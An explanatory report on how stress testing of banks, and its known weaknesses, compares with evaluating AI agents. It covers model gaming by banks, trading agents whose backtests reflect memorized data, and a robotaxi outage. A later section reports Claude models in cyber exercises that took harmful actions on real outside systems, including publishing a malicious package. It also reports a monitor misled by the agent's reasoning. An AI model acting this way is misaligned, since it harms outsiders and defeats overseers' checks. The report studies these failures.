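If the banks had kept their 2014 models, the 2016 test would have produced losses of €237 billion instead of €179 billion. Model changes therefore account for €58 billion of the €75 billion fall between the two tests. Changes in the banks' loans and a milder scenario account for the other €17 billion.

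On each year's loans and scenario, the banks' models from that year gave lower total losses than their models from the other year, 2014 or 2016, as if the banks had fitted them to that year's test. Growing optimism alone does not explain this, since the 2016 models would have given much higher losses in the 2014 test.

The pattern also holds across individual banks. Each additional 10% that new loans and the new scenario would have added to a bank's losses was associated with model changes that lowered losses by about 8%. Changes in banks' shares of bad loans did not explain the model changes. On average, keeping the old models would have added losses equal to 2.8% of a bank's CET1 capital, and 12% for the 20 banks that benefited most from the changes. If these are simple averages, model changes at the other 30 banks raised projected losses by about 3% of CET1 capital on average.

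Niepmann and Stebunovs interpret this as strategic adjustment, which is plausible but not certain. The 2016 models explained actual loan losses slightly better than the 2014 models, so the changes did not make the models less accurate overall. Supervisors can also demand changes before publication, and the data do not distinguish those from changes the banks made on their own initiative.

Part of the pattern in the table may be a statistical artefact. An estimated model is less reliable under another year's conditions, and in this type of model random errors raise the average predicted loss. If an error is equally likely to double or halve a loss of €100 million, the average prediction is €125 million. This would inflate both totals that combine one year's models with the other year's test, but it is less likely to explain the pattern across individual banks.

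### Hedges and copied models in the United States

US banks can't tailor the models used in the Fed's stress tests, because the Fed runs its own, but they can change what they own at the time of the test. Barr describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession resembling the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at rapidly rising prices. Barr says supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

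Large US banks also make their own projections under the Fed's scenario. Because the Fed's results determine how much capital they need, they have a reason to imitate its models instead of studying their own risks. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test* in the trade publication Risk.net (DFAST is the Dodd-Frank Act stress test, the Fed's annual exercise). If all banks use similar models, they are likely to overlook the same risks.

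The evidence that banks' models have converged on the Fed's is mixed. *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2015) compares the projections of the 18 largest banks with the Fed's. In the 2015 test, the banks projected a combined loss of about $160 billion and the Fed about $200 billion, a smaller gap than in the two previous years. But the gap in projected loan losses was about as large as in 2013.

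A follow-up, Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015), looked at individual banks. Their revenue projections moved toward the Fed's figures from the year before, but their projections of loan losses and net income did not. In almost half the cases where the Fed had projected higher loan losses than a bank, the bank lowered its own projection the next year.

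Later figures are also mixed. In one year the average gap between banks' and the Fed's stressed capital ratios shrank to 1.18 percentage points, according to Risk.net's *US banks improve stress test projections*. In 2024, the gap for the largest banks was the widest in at least six years, according to Risk.net's *US banks' stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024*. Describing a wider gap as worse accuracy assumes the Fed's figure is correct. Since the scenario never happened, a bank that disagreed with the Fed may have had the better model.

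All these comparisons predate October 2025, when the Fed published its models and made them much easier to copy. Convergence has also become harder to track, because since the 2019 reforms only the eight most systemically important US banks have had to run their own stress tests every year.

### The Bank of England's 2021 test

Supervisors may also come to prefer tests that produce reassuring results. David Aikman, a former Bank of England official who now directs Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, argues this in *Are stress tests still worth the stress?* (Systemic Risk Centre, February 2026).

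His main example is the Bank of England's 2021 test. The scenario added a new global recession to the damage from the pandemic, with an initial fall in world output about seven standard deviations below its historical average. Yet the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by only five to six percentage points, and no major bank fell below its pass mark. At the time, SRISK, a measure based on share prices, implied that UK banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital if world share prices fell severely.

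Aikman writes the test as

Δk = f(S)

where S is the severity of the scenario and Δk is the resulting fall in bank capital. He argues that the f in current tests is not credible for extreme values of S, because the calculated losses stay implausibly small as the scenario gets much worse.

Suppose, for example, that banks lose one point of capital for each unit of a recession's severity, up to severity 4. Beyond that, lenders stop renewing their loans to banks, forced sales drive down prices, and banks lose three points for each further unit. At severity 6, banks lose 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 points. A model fitted only to recessions milder than 4 predicts a loss of 6 points. It fits its data perfectly, so a backtest on those recessions would not reveal the error.

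Aikman argues that several of the tests' assumptions make such an error likely. The tests assume that funding markets keep working, though at higher prices, and that no large foreign bank collapses. They assume that banks know from the start when the recession will reach its worst point, which nobody knows in a real crisis. They also assume that banks draw down their capital buffers as intended and cut dividends to conserve capital. Aikman doubts that central banks themselves believe this last assumption, because they imposed explicit limits on dividends during the pandemic.

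His two headline numbers are weaker evidence than the argument about f. Under a normal distribution, a fall of seven standard deviations has a probability of about one in 800 billion, but world output fell by a similar amount in 2020, so the figure mostly reflects how calm the earlier data were. A short collapse followed by a quick recovery can also cause fewer defaults than a longer recession that starts more mildly.

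SRISK measures something different from the Bank's test. It compares the market value of a bank's shares after a crash with a fixed fraction of its assets, here 3.5%. Suppose a bank has £1,000 billion of assets and £50 billion of equity in its accounts, but its shares are worth only £30 billion because investors expect low profits. If the shares then lose a third of their value, they are worth £20 billion, which is £15 billion less than the required £35 billion, even if no borrower has defaulted. Aikman accepts that market measures are imperfect. The gap is a good reason to investigate the test's assumptions, but it does not establish that UK banks were short of £50 billion.

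### Why testers may prefer reassurance

The Bank of England supervises the banks it tests, so a test that finds many of them weak also suggests that the Bank's supervisors let them become weak. Aikman adds that senior officials move between central banks, international institutions and the banks themselves, so they gain little from publishing results that alarm markets. He worries that officials have too little reason to question a comforting result, though he does not accuse anyone of rigging the tests.

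He finds some support in the Bank's language. In 2016 it reported capital inadequacies at three banks. In 2017 it announced that, for the first time since the tests began, no bank needed to strengthen its capital. It described the 2021 exercise as a "cross-check" on its existing judgment that the system was resilient. The change in tone fits his argument, but banks had also been raising capital, which would make an honest tester sound more confident.

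Research on favoritism in the US test reaches conflicting conclusions. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2020), in *Bank Stress Testing*, found that the large trading banks, most plausibly "too big to fail", faced the toughest tests and failed more often than others, and that political and regulatory connections made no difference. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite an earlier study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Fed appeared to bias large banks' projected capital ratios upward. Both studies concern whether the Fed favors some banks over others. A tester could treat all banks equally and still make the test too easy for everyone, which is closer to what Aikman alleges.

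Tarullo gives more weight to routine. When the pandemic made the Fed's scenario outdated in March 2020, the Fed could have required new capital plans under its rules, based on an updated scenario. It admitted the problem but kept the old scenario and published the results in June as scheduled, alongside its simpler analysis of three harsher paths. Randal Quarles, the official in charge, argued that there was no time to restart. The Fed ran a full test with a new scenario later that year but did not use it to set capital requirements.

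Tarullo, like Borio and colleagues, thinks stress tests are most useful once a crisis has begun. On that view, the Fed missed its best opportunity since 2009 to use them because it kept to its routine. He grants that an outsider can't know how much the Fed acted out of inertia and how much out of a wish to let banks keep paying dividends.

### Preparing for one known scenario

Even if every bank and supervisor acts in good faith, a stress scenario that changes little from year to year keeps requiring less capital for some risks than for others. Suppose the small bank from the earlier example sells $1 billion of commercial property loans and buys long-term government bonds. Its projected loan losses fall by $88 million, and its risk-weighted assets drop from $8 billion to $7 billion because government bonds have a risk weight of zero. About $80 million of the avoided losses would have come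 by the seventh quarter, when the bank's capital is lowest. If its income stays the same, its capital at that point is $620 million instead of $540 million, and its lowest CET1 ratio rises from 6.75% to about 8.9%.

But if interest rates rose by two points and the bank had to sell its bonds, it would now lose $300 million instead of $200 million. The test doesn't measure this loss because interest rates fall in the Fed's scenario. If many banks make the same switch, they will also all sell bonds at the same time.

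Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, looked for signs that US banks had become more alike by removing general market movements from banks' stock returns and measuring how closely the remaining returns moved together. The average correlation between pairs of banks was 0.10 to 0.15 from 2009 to 2013, when regular testing under the Dodd-Frank Act began, and about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Insurers and other financial companies showed no comparable rise.

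The test results became more alike as well. Across 18 large banks, the standard deviation of the lowest projected capital ratio roughly halved between 2013 and 2018, from over two percentage points to just over one. Eight banks failed a test or passed only conditionally, and afterwards their share prices moved more closely with those of other tested banks. Tested banks also became more exposed to a risk factor that Gandhi and Purnanandam constructed to be unrelated to the scenarios' main variables.

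Stress testing probably explains only part of the increase in correlation. In the simplest comparison, the correlation rose by about 0.19 among banks below the size threshold for testing, and by 0.10 more than that among tested banks. The increase at untested banks was therefore about two thirds as large as the increase at tested banks.

The Fed could make it harder for banks to prepare by changing the scenario more each year, but then capital requirements would become less stable. Tarullo compares the 2008 financial crisis, which hit banks with large trading businesses hardest, with the 2020 shock, which mainly threatened ordinary lenders. If the Fed alternated between scenarios like these, a bank's requirement could rise and fall sharply while its business stayed the same. Banks lobby against such swings because the swings make it hard to plan dividends and attract investors. In Tarullo's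 account, the Fed gave way to this pressure between 2018 and 2021, when it released more information about its models and the special risks it added to each scenario became less important.

### The disclosure debate

Banks argue that it would be fairer for the Fed to disclose more about its models and scenarios. Covas (2024) argued in testimony to Congress that these are in effect rules because they help determine banks' capital requirements, and that federal law requires an agency to give public notice and take comments before it adopts a rule. In a reply to Tarullo, the Bank Policy Institute also argued that disclosure would have considerable benefits and few drawbacks.

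Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. He also expects the comments to be one-sided, because a bank has good reason to object when a model overstates its losses but little reason to point out when it understates them. If the Fed responded to such comments year after year, it would gradually weaken the requirements. Independent researchers could correct for this if they took part, but the proposed 2026 scenarios drew only five comments in total.

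Outside researchers can find mistakes in stress tests when regulators publish the details. Frame and colleagues could show what was wrong with the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac because the regulator had published its equations, and Niepmann and Stebunovs needed the detailed results that the EBA publishes. But both studies appeared after the events they examined, and the two mortgage companies failed even though the equations were public.

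A supervisor could publish detailed results, and even old models, without revealing the next scenario. That would give researchers most of what they need, but banks would still have no say before the test affects them. The fairness argument for giving them a say is strong as long as the result sets a legally binding requirement. Barr and Tarullo would therefore have the Fed set fixed capital requirements, raised so that total capital did not fall, and use the stress test mainly to gather information. A bank would then have less to gain from gaming the test and a weaker legal claim to see it in advance.

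### Stronger banks and harsher scenarios

Another reply to the critics is that banks pass because they are stronger. The average common equity ratio of the tested US banks rose from 4.9% in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2018, and stress tests helped raise it. The extra capital absorbs losses from any cause, including those that no scenario included. But higher capital does not show that the latest test is informative. As Tarullo points out, regulators could have raised capital just as much with higher fixed requirements. The special advantage of a stress test is that it can identify which banks need more capital.

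Supervisors can also make scenarios deliberately harsh to compensate for optimistic models. In the invented example, a test at severity 10 would give the correct loss of 10 points, but the supervisor would have to know the answer already to choose that severity. Harsher scenarios can also misjudge individual banks. Suppose bank A makes risky loans but has stable funding, while bank B makes safer loans but depends on short-term borrowing. The test models only loan losses, so the supervisor doubles them to be safe:

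| Loss in points of capital | Loan losses | Losses from a funding crisis | Actual total | Test result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Bank B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The average test result is 7 points, close enough to the actual average of 6.5 that it could satisfy a supervisor concerned only with total capital. But the test requires bank A to hold twice the capital it needs and bank B only half, which gives banks a reason to become more like bank B.

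Aikman objects that the practice also encourages complacency. If the authorities keep announcing that banks can survive something worse than any recession on record, investors may monitor banks less closely and banks may take more risk.

### Proposed remedies

Testing banks against several scenarios would make it harder for them to prepare for just one. Tarullo reports that many experts suggest four to six, since dozens would be impractical. The supervisor then has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 2, 3, 3 and 8 points in four scenarios. If the average of 4 sets the requirement, the bank can take on a risk that lowers its ratio by another 4 points in one scenario, and its requirement rises by only 1 point. If the worst result sets the requirement, the bank can add risk in the three milder scenarios without raising its requirement until the fall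 in one of them exceeds 8 points. Using the worst result protects better against a single disaster, but a very unusual scenario could then force banks to hold so much capital that they lend less.

An outside tester has less reason to protect the supervisor's reputation. Aikman notes that an International Monetary Fund (IMF) test in October 2020 was less reassuring than the supervisors' own tests, with about 30% of the world's most systemically important banks falling below a CET1 ratio of 8%. That threshold is well above the US minimum of 4.5%, so some of those banks would have passed the Fed's test. Independence also does not guarantee a better model, as the IMF's reassuring assessment of Iceland in 2008 showed.

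Aikman would prefer to replace pass marks with exploration. Supervisors would use reverse stress tests and ask each bank how its capital and funding respond to separate shocks, such as a fall in commercial property prices or the closure of a funding market. They could use the answers to map where the financial system is vulnerable, and small, separate shocks would keep the models closer to the data they were built on. The Bank of England has already run exploratory exercises on climate risk and market-wide liquidity, and is planning one on private markets.

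However, a test with no consequences may not get much attention. Tarullo favors separating tests from capital requirements only reluctantly, because he expects both banks and the Fed would put less effort into the tests. In 2009, supervisors were startled to find that many of the largest US banks needed days to add up what a single important counterparty owed them across all their divisions. Banks improved their systems after the Fed gained the power to block dividends and share buybacks at a bank with poor risk management, even if the bank had enough capital. That power gave managers a reason to take the work seriously without rewarding them for a low loss estimate. The Fed began to limit its use of this power in 2019 and dropped it in 2020.

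## How advanced AI systems behave when conditions change abruptly

A large language model's training data may already contain the answers to its first stress test, whereas a bank needs several rounds to learn what does well. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, including news reports and price histories. If a developer uses the events of 2022 to test a model trained in 2023, a good result may only reflect its training data.

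Developers also build agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as searching the news, writing code or buying shares. Researchers usually test how agents cope with new conditions by comparing their results before and after the training cutoff, the date when the model's training text ends.

### Trading agents before and after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training text ended in October 2023. The agents traded stocks in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. Their Sharpe ratios, which compare an investment's return above the risk-free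 rate with its volatility, were 51% to 62% lower.

Two further experiments suggest that the agents had relied on memory. In one, three language models answered 2,000 questions about share prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023, and scored between 85% and 93% depending on the type of question. In the other, the researchers changed the agents' inputs, for instance by deleting an earnings report or replacing real prices with random ones. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions. Some predictions would stay the same by chance because there were only a few possible answers, so those figures overstate the role of memory. But an agent that was analyzing the inputs should have changed its predictions more often.

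*Profit Mirage* describes the agents' returns as collapsing to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff, but this overstates the drop in its own figures. Returns fell by 50% to 72%, which leaves some profit, although an agent could have made money just by owning shares in a market that rose 13%. The paper also compares only one pair of periods, and different companies led the market in each.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) argues that every agent that buys shares looks skilled in a good year unless the tester separates the return from general market movements (beta) from the return from choosing well (alpha). *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) introduced a benchmark of Chinese stocks that splits each agent's return into the market's movement, lasting preferences such as favoring small companies, and stock picking. Most of the agents' returns came from the first two.

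### Memory or failure to adapt

When an agent does worse after its training cutoff, either it can no longer rely on outcomes it memorized or conditions have changed and it has failed to adjust. Hiding the names and dates in the older data helps to separate the two explanations. The table gives invented returns for two agents, after subtracting the market's return.

| | Before cutoff, names shown | Before cutoff, names hidden | After cutoff |
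| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that remembers | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Agent that fails to adapt | 8% | 8% | 1% |

Both agents drop from 8% to 1%, and someone who ran only the ordinary backtest could not tell them apart. Hiding company names is an imperfect control because it also removes useful knowledge, such as what a company sells. It can also fail if the model recognizes a famous price chart, so *From Knowing to Doing* used ten different attackers to check whether any could recover the identities.

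*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) compared results from before and after the training cutoff for agents that traded before earnings announcements and after bad news. Given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly called the direction of 59.2% of price moves before its cutoff. The advantage faded after the cutoff, which points to memory rather than a habit of answering "up" in a good year. The largest gain for any agent, about 0.33% per announcement, appeared only when the agent saw the stocks' names and the announcements predated its cutoff. No agent did better than simply buying, or than a logistic regression (a basic statistical formula) on the same numbers.

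*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes two studies with similar findings. In one, models recalled exact values of economic indicators and share indexes from before their training cutoff but none from after it. In the other, researchers estimated how likely a model was to have seen each outcome in training. Its forecasts were better where that likelihood was high, but the effect vanished after the cutoff. As an exception, the survey reports that models built only to forecast series of numbers did not reliably benefit from training on future data.

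Using a model with an early training cutoff does not fully solve the problem either. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's search tool can return an article published after the date of the simulated trade. Testers therefore have to control the model's memory and its information sources separately.

These results are bad news for anyone who bought a trading agent because of its backtest, but they are weak evidence about how well agents adapt to abrupt change. An agent that had no skill before a change provides no evidence about whether skill survives one.

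### Forecasting events after the cutoff

Questions about future events avoid the memory problem, and general models now do well on them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

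Individual professionals still had an edge in the summer round, where four of the ten beat every bot. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the team result with a second comparison, this time with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events.

This is the best evidence that language models can handle new situations, but it is an average, and most forecasting questions do not depend on a regime change. If 15 of 300 questions did, a team of bots that beat the professionals by 1 point per question on the other 285 and lost by 19 points per question on those 15 would tie with them overall.

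Following the same agents from day to day reveals more about how they update. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) did this by replaying the news of January to March 2026 to agents whose training had ended earlier. Each agent could search a library of about seven million articles, which grew every simulated day, and could revise its forecasts on 330 questions at any time. All five models tested became more accurate as news arrived, and the best, GPT-5.5, reached 25% accuracy. The agents had to come up with the possible answers themselves, and the researchers had removed easy questions, so 25% is a better score than it seems beside the Metaculus results.

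They also scored the probabilities:

score = 1 − Σ (probability given to each answer − 1 if it is correct, or 0 if not)²

An agent's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors in its probabilities, including the error on the correct answer if the agent never listed it. An agent that makes no prediction scores 0, and one that puts 75% on a wrong answer and nothing on the right one scores 1 − (0.75² + 1²), or −0.56. With their standard software, the agents running on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, scored below zero, which is worse than making no prediction. Software with forecasting guidelines and a structured memory raised their scores above zero without retraining.

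In early runs, agents based on DeepSeek and Qwen models made their forecasts on the first day and then advanced the calendar without updating them, until the researchers added instructions to do so. Agents also treated conclusions in their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. GPT-5.5 assigned a probability of at least one half to 27% of its wrong final answers. Its forecast for Nepal's next prime minister moved in the same direction as a betting market's but later, though on other questions its forecast moved first.

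### Open inputs and fixed inputs

A lending model takes the same list of inputs for every applicant, so it cannot use news that those inputs don't capture. Newspapers widely reported the end of US pandemic support in 2021, but a lender whose model had no input for government support could not give the model that information. Its staff had to adjust the predictions by hand, rebuild the model, or wait for borrowers to miss payments.

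A language model can take the newspaper article as input on the day of publication. Its answer changes because the input has changed, while its parameters stay fixed. Its input can therefore include a cause that is hidden from the lender's model. If its training text describes earlier cases in which a government withdrew support, what it learned from them may still apply.

This works only if the agent finds the article and gives it the right weight. An article about a program's end is also a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. A lender that needs to know whether defaults will rise by 20% or double still has to estimate that from data, and for an unprecedented change, the language model has no more relevant data than anyone else.

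### The San Francisco power cut

Physical systems raise a different problem, because a single event can stop many machines that would otherwise rarely fail together. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. A power cut is too brief to count as a regime change, but it is a good example of a common cause of failure.

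Most of the city's driverless taxis belong to Waymo, a sister company of Google. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But many of the requests came in at once, and the staff fell behind.

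Waymo (2026) told its California regulator in a January filing that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. According to the filing, requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. But the city's emergency management director told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately.

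829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the count of stops includes some caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that number is close to the count of stops, not cars. SFCTA also reported 63 manual retrievals and an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes.

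The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times during the outage, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold.

Adequate staffing can fail quickly when one event affects every car. Suppose a company has 800 self-driving cars and 70 assistants on duty, and each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment. If the cars' problems are independent, about 8 need help at once, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and 70 assistants seem far more than enough. If a power cut raises the chance to 10% for every car, about 80 need help. A queue forms, waiting cars block the ones behind them, and those cars then need help too. The correlation ρ in the Basel capital formula represents the same danger for loans, which is that a shared shock can make many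 of them default together.

Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, so the procedure would have passed a test based on them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Fortune (2025), attributed the trouble to how operations were managed, apparently not to the driving software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some cars were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the company handles each car separately.

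To handle power cuts, Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock on July 4, 2026, and blocked traffic. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in the Engadget article *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

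### When the simulation was real

An agent can also have all the information it needs and still act on an assumption that is no longer true. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four such cases involving its Claude models. In each, a model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, and it gained access to real outside systems.

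Four models were involved, in seven runs. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case of similar severity. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious program in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software.

The model had plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the actual run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated about 1% that way, explained 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

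The model could reasonably have had some initial doubt that it was on the real internet. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated environments and suspects that this inclines them to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each sign of reality is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, five independent signs bring the odds to about even, and ten make reality about 1,000 times as likely as simulation. The signs might not be independent, since a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. In another of the incidents, an internal research model concluded that it was working in such a copy, but nobody had told it that one existed, and building one would be extremely expensive.

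Recognizing the change was not enough to stop Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then reran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan. Its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the program by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

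A reminder of which systems belonged to the exercise made the model stop 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since. Silicon Valley Bank's managers behaved similarly when they saw a shortfall in their own liquidity test and switched to milder assumptions. The FutureSim agents' habit of treating old notes as facts is also similar.

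In one of the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it because the name matched. In another, the internal research model eventually realized that its surroundings were real and stopped immediately. This may have been luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the scenario.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Training may explain some of the improvement. Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 extra training on tasks that included impossible ones, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. The released Mythos 5, which did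 not get the extra training, scored 4.1.

### How often models share an error

If a company's models all make the same mistake, one change can cause many failures at once. Anthropic's figures for each model do not directly measure how often different models fail together. Two models that each fail in 30% of runs would both fail in 9% of runs if their errors were independent, and in 30% if their errors always coincided. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company do not measure this either, since they all came from one model.

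*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors on ordinary test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across developers. These were older models and the questions involved no sudden change, so the rate under new conditions could be higher or lower.

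Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Anthropic tested a monitoring system based on Claude Opus 4.8, meant to flag reckless behavior, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led the monitor to accept the false premise that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%, so it could evidently recognize the problem.

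However, models do not always fail together. In the simulated incident, the rate of severely harmful actions ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5, even though the models came from one company. Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity misuse offer a different kind of safeguard. The company had switched them off for the tests, but they would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied closely.

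Averaging many models can leave much of their error in place. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.1 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Weak bots probably account for much of that gap, but averaging would have canceled more of their errors if those errors had been independent.

### What evaluators find hard to test

Anthropic did not anticipate the incidents in its tests before release. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, but a model that concludes the test environment is simulated is correct. Anthropic therefore can't be sure whether a harmful action in the test predicts what the model would do on the real internet, where the same conclusion would be false.

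Replaying real events avoids an artificial test environment, but it works best for forecasting. An agent's prediction about an election does not change the next day's news, so researchers can give many agents the same three months of news. But an agent that sells shares or sends emails changes what happens next, and nobody has a record of how people would have responded. Testing such an agent live gives realistic results, but it is slow, poses some risk to outsiders, and does not let researchers repeat the same conditions for another model.

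Practitioners in finance have similar worries. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority brought together more than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators. Naman Goel summarizes an anonymous poll of them in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*. Respondents thought the most underestimated risk was failures that appear only in live, interconnected environments. They considered behavior in changing environments important and hard to test well with current methods. One of the hardest questions to answer credibly, they said, was whether monitoring would catch a harmful failure in time.

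A company that buys its model from an outside developer may be able to test only the model's answers to chosen inputs. Participants also noted that people cannot write or review enough test cases for agents, and that using one language model to grade another works better for summaries than for decisions. They rated stress tests and adversarial tests, in which the tester tries to make the system fail, as more informative about agents than standard benchmarks. They expected banks, regulators and academics to disagree most about how much evidence is enough. The poll collected opinions from a small, invited group, so it is better evidence of where practitioners feel they lack information than of how often agents fail.

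## Which parts of bank stress testing carry over to AI evaluation

The AI stress tests that British lawmakers have called for would test the financial system, not AI systems. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, in January 2026. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

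In a stress test where AI causes the shock, the tester measures whether banks and markets survive it. A test of an AI system measures whether the AI itself fails under a shock from elsewhere. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described one risk of each kind. The first is that trading models might work so well that most of the market adopts the same kind, and a shock then makes them all sell at once. Examining any single model would not reveal this danger. The second is that one firm's model might have a flaw that emerges only when conditions change. Hall's answer was to examine the model closely and give it an off switch.

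In the Bank's April reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests are valuable and described work in progress: scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy, AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests, and simulations to test whether AI trading agents would herd. In its July *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England (2026) judged that recent AI models had significantly increased the risk from cyberattacks and operational failures. It pointed firms to a joint statement from May and set out a framework for monitoring AI's effects on markets. But the system-wide exercise it was then running concerned private markets, not AI. By July, the Bank had done a fair amount of preparation but had not reported the dedicated test the committee wanted.

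Someone testing an AI system could try to borrow seven parts of a bank stress test:

| Bank stress test | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| Scenario variables, such as unemployment | Premises the system relies on, such as an up-to-date database |
| Model that turns the scenario into losses | Running the system itself with those premises broken |
| Unit of loss (money) | Failed tasks, weighted by the harm they do |
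| Long-run average default rate | Failure rate averaged over ordinary and bad days |
| Capital buffer | Limits on autonomy, human fallback, rollback to an older version |
| Independent supervisor | A government institute, or outside evaluators working inside the developer |
| Higher capital requirement | Fewer permissions or a delayed release |

### Scenarios, and the step from scenario to harm

A bank supervisor can describe a recession with a few numbers that matter to every bank, such as the unemployment rate. AI agents have no such shared measures. Each agent depends on different facts about its surroundings, which nobody checks because they usually hold. For example, Waymo's cars relied on a person answering their requests quickly, and the Claude models relied on being told the truth about their internet connection.

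Some premises can be measured on a scale, such as the number of messages an hour or the length of an outage. A tester can set these from records of past incidents, much as the Fed bases the rise in unemployment in its scenarios on postwar recessions. Other premises are either true or false. A scenario written for one company's agents will also seldom suit another's, so results are harder to compare than those of banks tested on a common scenario. Reverse stress tests transfer better because they start from a harm, such as an agent sending a customer's data to a stranger, and work back to the premises that would have to fail for it to happen. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) thinks bank supervisors should also use them more.

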